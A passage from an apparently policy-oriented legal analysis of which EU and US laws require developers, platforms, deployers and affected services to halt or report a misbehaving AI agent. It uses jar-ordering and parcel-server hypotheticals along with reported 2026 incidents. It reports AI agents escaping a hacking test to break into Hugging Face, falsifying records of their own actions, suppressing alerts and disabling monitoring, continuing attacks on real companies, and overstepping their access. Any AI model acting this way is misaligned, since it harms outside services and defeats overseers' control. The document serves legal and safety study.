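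| **GDPR, controller** (May 2018) | Controller secures its data | Controller tells authority, and people at high risk | 72 hours for the authority, without undue delay for people | Applies to the parcel company |
| **NIS2** (October 2024) | Company handles incidents in its own systems | Company tells response team or authority | 24 hours, 72 hours, then one month | Applies to the parcel company if the incident is significant |
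| **DORA** (January 2025) | Financial firm contains incidents in its own systems | Firm tells authority and affected clients | 4 hours after classification and at most 24 after awareness, then 72 hours, then one month | Would apply if the victim were a bank |
| **Cyber Resilience Act, reporting** (September 2026) | No duty to stop | Maker tells response team, ENISA and affected users | 24 hours, 72 hours, then 14 days after a fix or one month | Would probably apply only if an attacker exploited a product's flaw |

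The parcel company has the most urgent duties, although it had nothing to do with the agent. It must secure its server, which in practice means disabling the password, and report to two authorities within days. The Lyon company and the Dublin platform can stop the agent, but none of these rules specifically requires them to.

### Does anyone have to warn the parcel company?

None of these rules gives the parcel company a general right to a warning from the companies behind the agent. The Lyon company could find the records in the agent's workspace, and the American company could report the incident to the AI Office, without either having to contact the parcel company in Milan. Duties to notify someone other than an authority apply between parties that already have a relationship, such as a processor and its controller or a software maker and its users. The parcel company's customers are better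 protected, because the company must tell them if the risk to them is high.

An authority that receives a report could pass the warning on, but this adds a step and possibly several days. The AI Office must promptly share some high-risk incident reports with a national authority, but that authority's job is to supervise the provider. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that dividing enforcement between the AI Office and national authorities could delay intervention. A law could fill the gap by imposing the same duty to warn as the sample contract clause. The GDPR already allows companies to send breach notices before they know the cause.

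### Who can be sued

The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so an injured person can claim compensation for a defect without proving that anyone was careless. The person can sue the agent's manufacturer, which would usually be the platform, and the maker of a defective component, such as the model. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer or the manufacturer's EU representative can also be liable. A company that only uses the agent is not liable under the directive unless it has substantially modified it.

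The parcel company cannot claim under the directive, because only individuals can. They can claim for death, injury, damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data they don't use professionally. If a coding agent deleted someone's family photos, that person might have a claim. PocketOS would not, because its lost database belonged to a business. The parcel company's customers probably would not either, since the agent copied their data and left the originals intact.

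Those customers can seek compensation under the GDPR from a controller or processor that broke the regulation. That could be the parcel company if it left an old password working, or the Lyon company if it misused the records. The parcel company would have to rely on national law to recover its own costs. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims over AI.

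The directive gives manufacturers a reason to keep their logs. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer does not, the court must presume the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

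## What does American law require of each party?

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that regulate developers of the largest AI models. The other rules come from older laws on data breaches, hacking and unfair business practices. If all the companies in the jar case were in California, none of these laws would specifically require any of them to stop the orders or warn the others.

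### Three state laws with one definition of an incident

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) has been in force since January 1, 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) take effect on January 1, 2027.

The three texts share most of their wording. Each applies to a "frontier developer", meaning someone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. That is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. An agent platform that only adapts another company's model would probably not qualify, because it would have to use that many operations itself.

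A frontier developer must report any "critical safety incident", which all three laws define in the same way. It means any of the following:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) without permission, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm. Such a risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
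- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens during an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

Summaries can make these laws sound broader than they are. For example, MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* lists loss of control as a reportable event, but the law requires reporting it only if it hurts or kills someone.

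| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| **Who must report** | Frontier developers | Frontier developers, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | Frontier developers |
| **Deadline** | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe that an incident has occurred |
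| **Who receives the report** | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| **Duties of platforms, deployers and affected services** | None | None | None |
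| **Duty to warn the affected service** | None | None | None |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three laws also require the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. In California and New York, frontier developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less have the same duty to report incidents as larger ones, but only the larger ones can be penalized for failing to report.

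The laws come closest to requiring a halt by making large developers publish safety frameworks. In California, the framework must cover how the company responds to critical safety incidents and manages the risks of using its models internally. The attorney general can seek a penalty if the company breaks its framework, so a developer that promised to halt any dangerous run within an hour would have to do so. But each company decides what to promise, and a vague promise is harder to break. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, and the auditor could at least check whether the company follows its framework.

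### Did SB 53 cover the break-in at Hugging Face?

In the week OpenAI disclosed its role, the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED said in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that SB 53 did not require the company to report the break-in. It explained that the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

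The text excludes evaluations only in the clause on models that deceive their developer, and a California State Assembly committee analysis presents the definition the same way. If a developer lost control of a model during a test and someone died, the developer would have to report the death. The exclusion in the deception clause covers only evaluations designed to elicit that deception. OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack, so the exclusion probably would not have applied.

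KQED had a stronger case on harm, because the attack injured nobody and nothing suggests that it caused anywhere near $1 billion in damage. Only the deception clause, which KQED's summary of reportable incidents omits, could still make the attack reportable.

There is some evidence that that clause applies, because some of the agents falsified records of their own actions. OpenAI says the attempts it observed did not affect its monitors' logs, but the clause covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques" and may apply even if the deception fails. It is harder to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Agents that leave a test and attack another company are a worrying sign, but the harm at Hugging Face was far smaller than the harm the law describes.

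The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) considers it "far from clear" whether the breach triggered a duty to report. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services, said at a hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. His view may not be final, because he spoke 16 days before OpenAI published its technical report and only the attorney general can enforce the law. KQED was probably right that OpenAI had no duty to report, but it was wrong about the exclusion.

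A report would have come too late to help Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered on July 20 that its agents were the attackers, a week after Hugging Face had stopped them. A 15-day reporting deadline would have fallen on August 4, two weeks after OpenAI's public announcement.

A duty to report earlier warning signs might have been more useful. On July 5, OpenAI's responders found that agents had broken into the company's own package server. Under a 72-hour reporting deadline, a report of that break-in would have been due on July 8, three days before the agents first took secrets from Hugging Face. Preparing the report might also have alerted OpenAI's leaders to the agents' message board.

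Both OpenAI and state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, have since called for changes to the law. OpenAI had opposed it before asking California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company wants the state to amend the law to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Wiener told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong. By September he considered it a mistake that the law did not cover the hack (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

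### The definition New York gave up

The RAISE Act, as New York originally passed it, would probably have required OpenAI to report the break-in. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, developers would have had to report events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as a model autonomously doing something "other than at the request of a user". The National Law Review adds that reportable events included critical failures of technical or administrative controls. Nobody had asked OpenAI's agents to enter Hugging Face, and OpenAI's controls had failed to keep them off the internet.

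The governor signed that version on December 19, 2025, and it was due to take effect 90 days later. The governor then signed an amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the definition with California's and moved the start date to January 2027. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to the current $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

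A single definition simplifies compliance for a developer that operates in several states, but an incident outside California's definition is also outside the other two. New York's law is further limited to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. An unreleased research model led the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had developed and run such a model entirely outside New York, the state's law would not apply to it.

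### What happens to a report

Under all three laws, the developer reports to the state, and the state may pass the report to other government bodies. None of the laws requires the state to warn the affected service. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the annual summaries the states must publish will leave out names. LawAI argues that observing real incidents helps governments settle disagreements about the risks and prepare for later events. These laws could serve that purpose, but a company under attack needs the information much sooner.

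An affected service can also file a report, because each state must provide a way for members of the public to do so. State officials must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public. Hugging Face could not have named the model in July, but it could have described the attack.

New York will require every large developer to name three contacts to answer questions from government bodies. The state will publish a list of the developers that have filed, but the list will leave out those contacts, so the wholesaler could not use it to find someone to call. The New York office has the power to add reporting and publication requirements, and it could consider asking developers to publish an emergency contact for affected services.

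### Data breaches and critical infrastructure

Every state has a data breach law. In general, a business must tell people when someone acquires certain personal information about them without permission. A company that stores data for another business must tell that business about the breach. As under the GDPR, the main duties fall on the organisation that held the data, even if someone else's agent took it.

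California's breach law covers less information than the GDPR. It applies to a person's name combined with a sensitive detail, such as a social security number or medical information, and to login details for an online account. If the parcel company were in California, it would probably not have to tell its customers that an agent had copied their names, addresses and delivery notes. If the agent had copied their email addresses and passwords, the company would have 30 days to notify them. The five datasets opened at Hugging Face apparently concerned cybersecurity tests, so the access to them probably did not require a notice.

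The deadlines in SB 315 resemble those in breach laws, but MS Law Group points out that a model's behaviour triggers them, rather than the exposure of personal data. According to KQED, no law in force requires an AI developer to tell the public that its models have escaped from a test, although California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, will require covered organisations to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. These requirements are not yet in force because CISA has not finished the rule that implements them. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) reported that the agency had missed its legal deadline and expected to finish in September.

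CISA missed that date too. It sent the final rule to the White House on October 1, according to Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026), which described the scope as still open. The rule was still awaiting review there on November 10, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). Meanwhile, CISA has added more detail about attackers' methods to its existing reporting form.

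Like the breach laws, CIRCIA puts the duty on the victim. The parcel company might be covered, depending on the rule's final scope, but the kitchenware wholesaler probably would not be. The rule could still help contain an attack on several companies, because CISA might recognise the same agent's activity in their reports and warn other companies.

### Why hacking law fits these incidents poorly

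The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety, told KQED that if a foreign state had deliberately done what OpenAI's agents did, it would likely be a criminal violation of the act and could lead to an indictment or sanctions. The stolen credentials and the damage would be the same, but OpenAI's staff did not intend to access Hugging Face.

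Carelessness cannot easily substitute for intent under the act, which covers people who recklessly cause damage only if they first intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation. On June 27, OpenAI's staff let a run continue after seeing agents scan the company's own research network. That may have been reckless, but it did not show that they intended to enter another company's system.

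In four runs during Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company and continued the attack. If an employee had done the same, a prosecutor could charge the employee and perhaps the employer. An AI agent is not a person the law can punish, and it is unclear whether a court would treat a model's written reasoning as evidence of its developer's intent.

The legal position would probably change once the operator knew where its agent was. If the Lyon company learned that its coding agent was inside the parcel company's server and chose to let it continue, a court might well treat any further access as intentional. Hacking law therefore gives an operator a reason to stop an agent after a warning, so a warning from the affected service is especially useful.

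Accidents often involve no unauthorised access. The shop had given its agent the wholesaler's key for placing orders, so the jar flood was more like a machine malfunction than a break-in. At PocketOS, the agent deleted the company's data with the company's own Railway token.

Victims can bring civil claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but they face the same problem of intent. They could instead sue for negligence by showing that the company failed to take reasonable care. OpenAI's missed warnings in May and June would be useful evidence in such a case. But courts in many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, which may be all an affected service has suffered.

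The new state laws do little to help victims recover those losses. New York's act gives them no right to sue over violations, and Carahsoft, which supplies technology to governments, reports the same of Illinois's act. New York's act also lets large developers argue that someone else caused the harm. If the developer, platform and deployer were separate companies, each would probably make that argument against the others.

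### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and of misleading people about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

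The suit relies on two general laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law protects rights that a community shares. The suit largely avoids the problem of intent, because Bonta does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face.

California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) also reports more than 80 cases. If these numbers are right, the public knew about roughly a third of the cases at most. They do not show how many of the undisclosed cases reached an outside system or caused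 harm, but they suggest that voluntary disclosure gives a very incomplete picture.

The complaint also cites OpenAI's October statement that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Those agents may fit SB 53's deception clause better than the ones that attacked Hugging Face, because they were working outside an evaluation. Their behaviour would still have to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

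Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to end the alleged unlawful practices and remove the nuisance. He also seeks restitution, the surrender of any profits from the practices, and a $2,500 penalty for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the penalties for both defendants would total $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court counted violations differently, for instance by the number of people who saw a misleading statement.

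Court orders could do more than the penalties to prevent or contain another incident. A judge might require OpenAI to isolate its tests better, monitor them continuously, or maintain a reliable way to halt them. OpenAI would then have an enforceable duty that no American AI law now imposes. But the order would bind only OpenAI, and the case could take years.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards, and its new framework for recognising agents that depart from their instructions or goals. He also said the company would continue to work with the attorney general on safety standards for the whole industry.

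Anthropic's incidents support Pusateri's point that the problem is not unique to OpenAI. They do less to rebut the claim that OpenAI ignored its own warnings, since OpenAI has admitted weaknesses in how it handled those warnings.

On August 3, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, citing possible violations of consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They asked it to protect whistleblowers and to stop similar hacking evaluations until it showed that it could run them safely. By then, OpenAI had blocked ExploitGym.

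The letter may have done more to preserve evidence. OpenAI's standard contracts do not require anyone to keep incident logs, but the attorneys general listed 11 kinds of material to preserve and warned OpenAI of court sanctions if it did not keep them. Alabama then issued a subpoena under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced the subpoena on August 24.

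### When the government forces a model offline

The federal government has already forced a company to withdraw AI models without waiting for a lawsuit. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict foreign access to certain technology, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1.

That month the president also signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework in which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement. But OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice.

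Export controls are a poor tool for stopping a single agent. The June order concerned only foreign nationals, but every user lost the two models. In the jar case, the same measure would take the model away from every business that used it, just to stop one shop's agent. It would leave the wholesaler's key active, and a platform that could switch to another company's model might keep ordering jars.

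A bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress would set a stricter test for government intervention. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Politico published the confidential draft on October 16, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

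Requiring a court's approval would protect developers and their customers from an arbitrary shutdown. It makes sense for a dispute over whether a company may release a model, where both sides have time to present evidence. The process would have been little help in July, when the attack on Hugging Face lasted about 58 hours, mostly over a weekend, and nobody there knew whose model was behind it. If the bill defined "catastrophic" as the states do, the government would also have had to show an imminent threat to more than 50 people or an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage.

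The draft would also override some state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so Congress could remove California's duty to report without creating a federal duty to stop an agent or warn its victim. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

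## Who should have to act when several parties could?

The law mostly leaves this question open. Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system. None fully specifies how several parties should coordinate a stop or when the system may run again. Anyone writing a better rule must choose among four companies that can each do part of the job.

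### The cheapest avoider of harm

Law and economics has a standard method for making such choices. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, asked where the costs of harms such as accidents and pollution should fall if the only aim is efficiency. Their answer has three steps:

1. If nobody is sure whether an activity is worth the harm it causes, the cost should fall on the party best placed to compare the two.
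2. For accidents and pollution, that suggests the party that "can most cheaply avoid" the harm.
3. If nobody knows who that is, the cost should fall on the party that can most easily get the cheapest avoider to act, for example by paying it.

A party that bears the cost of an accident has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the accident, without waiting for a court to order it. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) uses this idea to argue for strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness.

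Suppose the jar flood costs the wholesaler $40,000. The agent service could have prevented it by limiting retries, which might take an engineer an afternoon and cost $500. The shop could have paid someone $1,000 every weekend to watch the agent. The wholesaler could have limited orders, which would have cost $2,000 and somewhat annoyed its larger customers. The agent service is therefore the cheapest avoider. The third step also points to the agent service, because it has contracts with both the shop and the AI company, while the wholesaler can bargain only with the shop.

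Once the flood has started, the wholesaler becomes the party that can prevent its own further losses most cheaply, by refusing the key, although it did nothing to cause them. Calabresi and Melamed recognised that efficiency is only one consideration in deciding who should bear a cost, along with the distribution of wealth and other concerns of justice. A legislature could therefore expect the wholesaler to refuse the key and still make another company pay for the weekend's losses.

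*The Economics of Strict Liability* summarises the argument of Rizzo, who doubts that courts can identify which party could have avoided the harm most cheaply when technology is changing. He would hold whoever caused the harm liable, even if they behaved reasonably. His doubt applies strongly to agents, because their makers change them every few months. But his solution works less well for agents, because several companies usually contribute to the harm and a court would still have to choose among them.

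### The deployer chose the task and the access

The shop chose to have an agent order jars, gave it the wholesaler's key, and benefits when it works. The shop also knows what it wants. An engineer at the agent service might not be sure whether 6,000 orders were a mistake, but anyone at the shop would know that they were. Reed and colleagues also look first to the firm that uses the AI, noting that it governs the service in which the AI acts on its behalf. They expect the firm to set technical limits on what the AI can do, since a policy of reviewing its decisions is not enough.

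Reed and colleagues also give the best reply to this view. If the law places all responsibility on the user, the user must answer for risks it cannot understand or control, such as a retry rule in someone else's software. A small deployer may also have nobody awake when the agent goes wrong.

Even an attentive owner may have less control than the law assumes. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, chat server access and the ability to run commands. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail. The agents did not reliably act as if accountable to their owners, and tended to satisfy whoever had spoken most urgently, recently or forcefully. One agent disabled its owner's email system to protect another person's secret, but the secret could still be recovered. In another case, agents turned short requests into background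 processes with no end point.

Shapira and colleagues list five candidates for blame in the email case: the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who had not set access controls, the developers whose software gave the agent unrestricted access, and the model provider whose training left the agent open to such pressure. They do not choose among the five. They set out to find failures, so their study cannot show how common failures are, but it undermines the idea that a deployer controls an agent simply by instructing it. The case for requiring deployers to keep a working off switch still holds, because the owners in the study kept administrative control of the machines their agents ran on.

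If the deployer also has to pay, the victim may not recover the full loss. In research with mock jurors, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) found that blame shifted from the AI system to its user, who usually has less money than the company that deployed it. The paper proposes joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the full amount from any one of the parties at fault. Nevada generally divides liability for negligence by each party's share of fault, but keeps the joint rule for spills of hazardous substances. If the joint rule also covered agents, and both the shop and the agent service had been negligent, the wholesaler could recover the full amount from the agent service even if a jury mostly blamed the shop.

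### The platform runs the loop

The platform can end one run in seconds without affecting other customers, and it normally sees every step the agent takes. In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess argues that the platform is responsible, using promise theory, a method for analysing systems made of independent parts. The theory's central rule is that no part can promise anything on behalf of another, so whoever receives a request and could refuse it is responsible for accepting it. The "wrapper", the coordinating software around the model, determines whether to act on the model's reply, however bad it is. Burgess therefore gives the wrapper the "ultimate responsibility" for protecting the user and cleaning up harm to third parties.

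This rule is a good answer to a platform that blames the model for a request the platform's own software sent. But it is too broad, because it would also make the wholesaler responsible for accepting the orders and Hugging Face responsible for accepting stolen keys. Burgess also gives the agent's owner "ultimate" responsibility and the end user "final" responsibility, so it is unclear which of the three should act if they disagree.

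In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) divide responsibility in a way that is easier to apply. They study agents that work inside a customer's account on someone else's service, and propose that the party best placed to prevent, monitor or control each risk should be responsible for it. Their "agent provider" is roughly the agent platform, and their "host platform" is the service in which the agent acts.

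| Party in the paper | In the jar case | Primary responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent provider** | Agent service | Actions beyond the agent's authority, unsafe automation under its control, privacy breaches, missing logs, misleading claims of compliance, ignored revocations or rate limits |
| **Host platform** | Wholesaler | Arbitrary or self-serving blocks on certified agents, refusal of valid credentials, failure to log reasons, careless login or interface security |
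| **Account holder** | Shop | Intentional use of a malicious agent, fraudulent instructions, unlawful use, warnings knowingly overridden |
| **Independent certifier** | None | Grossly negligent or corrupt reviews, unmanaged conflicts of interest, outdated standards, failure to follow its own procedures |

The agent service would be responsible for the jar flood, because a certified agent has to follow limits on request rates and retries. The shop did not knowingly do anything wrong and would probably bear no primary responsibility. But the table has no row for the model provider and does not require anyone to warn the other companies. The table also concerns liability, and Zhang and Xu acknowledge that their economic model does not produce a unique liability rule.

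*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* also tends to favour the user. It makes each party's share proportional to its causal contribution, but only if that party could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Institutions such as standards bodies take any remaining share. In the jar case, the flood required both the shop's instruction and the retry rule, so each was a full cause. But only the agent service could reasonably have foreseen that its software would repeat orders indefinitely, so its share would be much larger.

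The platform does not know what its customer wants, so it can't easily tell a fault from normal activity. A thousand orders may be a fault for one shop and normal business for another. In some cases, there is also no platform company that can step in. Shapira and colleagues used OpenClaw, open-source software that people can run on their own devices, and its developers cannot stop an agent that someone else is running. The deployer then has to do the platform's job as well.

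### The model provider sees many customers at once

A model provider that supplies ten platforms can see a pattern in faults that may look small to each platform. A platform also sees many customers, but only its own. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports a growing consensus among scholars, with various caveats, that AI developers, rather than users or operators, are the cheapest avoiders, meaning they can prevent harm at the lowest cost, but it leaves that debate to others.

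*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reaches a similar result through criminology. It examines 18 incidents and assigns preventive duties according to who controlled the agent, its target or the setting. The developer had the main duty in most types of incident. But many of these incidents happened during training or testing, and in the largest one the developer was also running the agents, so the result is weaker evidence about a provider whose customer's customer runs the agent.

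According to *Regulating AI Agents*, a provider can handle some risks more reliably than each platform can. For example, it can train a model not to produce prohibited content, which saves every platform from building the same safeguard. But the provider cannot fully anticipate risks, such as the retry rule, that arise from a particular combination of tools, settings and surroundings.

A strict duty could also change who builds agents. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) considers a higher standard of care for agents that specialise in one field. Kolt warns that OpenAI and Google might then leave such agents to companies with less money, whose products could be less safe. A provider with a strict duty to halt might also refuse to serve small platforms. Some of those platforms would probably switch to open-weight models that no provider can halt.

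### The affected service sees the harm

The affected service can often see damage before anyone knows that an agent is causing it, and can protect its own system without anyone's permission. Lemieux and Abouzeid found that the easiest interventions in three cases were at the services that agents reached or used, including PyPI's blocklist and GitHub's identity checks.

They also caution that a victim's ability to block an agent does not by itself create a duty to do so. Any such duty would need a separate basis in law or contract and should take account of the victim's resources. This limit is right because fining a victim for blocking too slowly would punish it for the actions of someone else's agent. A milder rule could reduce the victim's compensation for losses it could easily have avoided after noticing the problem.

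A block also protects only the service that imposes it. If the agent is harming others, the total damage depends much more on what happens after the block.

### Ten services and one agent

Suppose an agent is costing ten services $1,000 a minute each. One service detects the agent and blocks it at minute 5. The other nine don't notice it and keep losing money until the deployer halts the agent.

| What happens | Loss to the service that detects it | Loss to the other nine | Total |
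|---|---|---|---|
| No block, halt after a day | $1,440,000 | $12,960,000 | $14,400,000 |
| Block at minute 5, halt after a day | $5,000 | $12,960,000 | $12,965,000 |
| No block, halt at minute 30 | $30,000 | $270,000 | $300,000 |
| Block at minute 5, halt at minute 30 | $5,000 | $270,000 | $275,000 |

If the halt takes a day, the block saves the first service $1,435,000 but reduces the total by only about 10%. If the service also sends a notice that leads to a halt at minute 30, the total falls by another $12,690,000. Every minute between the block and the halt costs the other services $9,000, so delaying the notice by an hour to make it more complete would cost them $540,000.

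The first service affected has a strong reason to block the agent, but once it has stopped its own losses, it has no direct financial reason to notify anyone else. Sending a notice might expose it to legal fees or embarrassment. This is a good argument for requiring a short notice, or at least for protecting companies that send one in good faith.

The size of these savings depends on several assumptions:

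- **Losses grow steadily.** *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) describes agents that deleted databases or wiped home directories with a single tool call. If the agent did $30,000 of damage to all ten services in the first minute, the total would be $300,000 whatever anyone did afterwards. But if it reached a new service every ten minutes, a halt just before minute 30 would limit the loss to three services and $90,000.
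- **The other nine notice nothing for a day.** If they all blocked the agent after two hours, the total without a halt would be $1,085,000. The notice would then save $810,000.
- **The agent does not shift its effort.** Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that blocking one route can produce new ones. If the agent moved all its activity to the remaining nine services, their combined losses would rise to $10,000 a minute. With a halt at minute 30, the total would be $300,000, the same as without the block.
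- **The notice works.** It has to reach someone who can find the run within 25 minutes. In July, AISI needed about an hour to stop agents on its own systems.
- **The halt is complete.** A copied key or a scheduled job could continue the damage after the run ends.

Under most of these assumptions, a fast halt is much more useful than one early block. Neither can replace narrow permissions and a way to undo changes when damage happens in seconds.

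### Duties for everyone, in a fixed order

A fifth view is that all four parties should have duties. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the economics of accident law to explain why. If several parties can each reduce a harm and one of them bears none of the loss, that party will tend to do too little to prevent it. Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop an agentic system at each point where it can be stopped, and a public emergency power over the infrastructure the system uses.

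However, being able to stop an incident helps little if everyone leaves it to someone else. Perez describes an accident in February 2026, when a man fell on an escalator in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. Such inaction is unusual. In research Perez cites, at least one bystander intervened in nine of ten public conflicts. But the bystanders to an agent incident are companies, whose lawyers and confidentiality clauses give them more reasons to hesitate.

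A fixed order of duties might look like this:

1. The affected service blocks the access it can see and sends a notice.
2. The platform pauses the matching run and keeps the records.
3. The deployer revokes credentials, looks for other jobs and agents, and decides with the platform whether the work can safely resume.
4. The model provider blocks the user if the platform fails to act, and checks whether other customers' agents are doing the same thing.

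This order gives each task to the party that can probably do it most cheaply. Its main weakness is delay, because every company has an excuse to wait for the one before it. In the ten-service example, suppose the platform has 30 minutes to respond to a notice sent at minute 5, and ignores it. If the provider is notified only at minute 35 and needs another 30 minutes, it halts the agent at minute 65 and the total loss is $590,000. If the service notifies both companies at minute 5, the provider can find the account while it waits for the platform and halt the agent at minute 35, for a total loss of $320,000.

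The order also needs exceptions. If the deployer appears to be using the agent for a deliberate attack, the platform should pause the run and preserve the records before contacting the deployer, because an early warning would give it time to destroy evidence. If the deployer runs an open-weight model on its own computers, it has to do the model provider's and platform's work as well as its own, and a hosting company may be the only outsider that can stop the agent.

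### What a duty to halt would cost

A halt can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose the agent in the ten-service example also does work worth $200 a minute to its deployer. Pausing that run for 30 minutes to check a report costs $6,000. If the report is true, the pause prevents $270,000 of losses at the nine unprotected services. Pausing the run is therefore worthwhile if the report has more than about a 2% chance of being true.

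If the model provider instead suspended a whole platform with 1,000 similar customers, the suspension would cost those customers $200,000 a minute to prevent losses of $9,000 a minute. Even a true report would not justify the suspension. A duty to halt should therefore require the narrowest stop that works, and a provider that cannot separate one user from another should have to build that ability first.

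The US government's June order against two Anthropic models shows that the parties also need to agree on the evidence. According to Perez, the government pointed to a demonstrated way to bypass the models' safeguards, but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. Full access returned after Anthropic trained a filter to block the bypass. A rule for halting an agent should also include a test for restarting it, or a cautious company may leave it off long after the danger has passed.

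Malicious reports would be harder to handle if companies faced penalties for ignoring genuine ones. In one test by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher emailed two agents, claimed to be their real owner and said that an impostor had taken over his accounts. Both agents refused to obey. But they confirmed their decision by asking the chat account that the email described as stolen, and a thief controlling that account would have given the same answer. They also rejected every other form of proof the researcher offered, so a real owner who had lost his accounts could not have regained control.

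A platform that receives a report could make either mistake. It should compare the report with its own logs and contact the deployer using details it already has, never an address in the report. Penalties for knowingly false reports would discourage some abuse but would not deter an anonymous attacker in another country.

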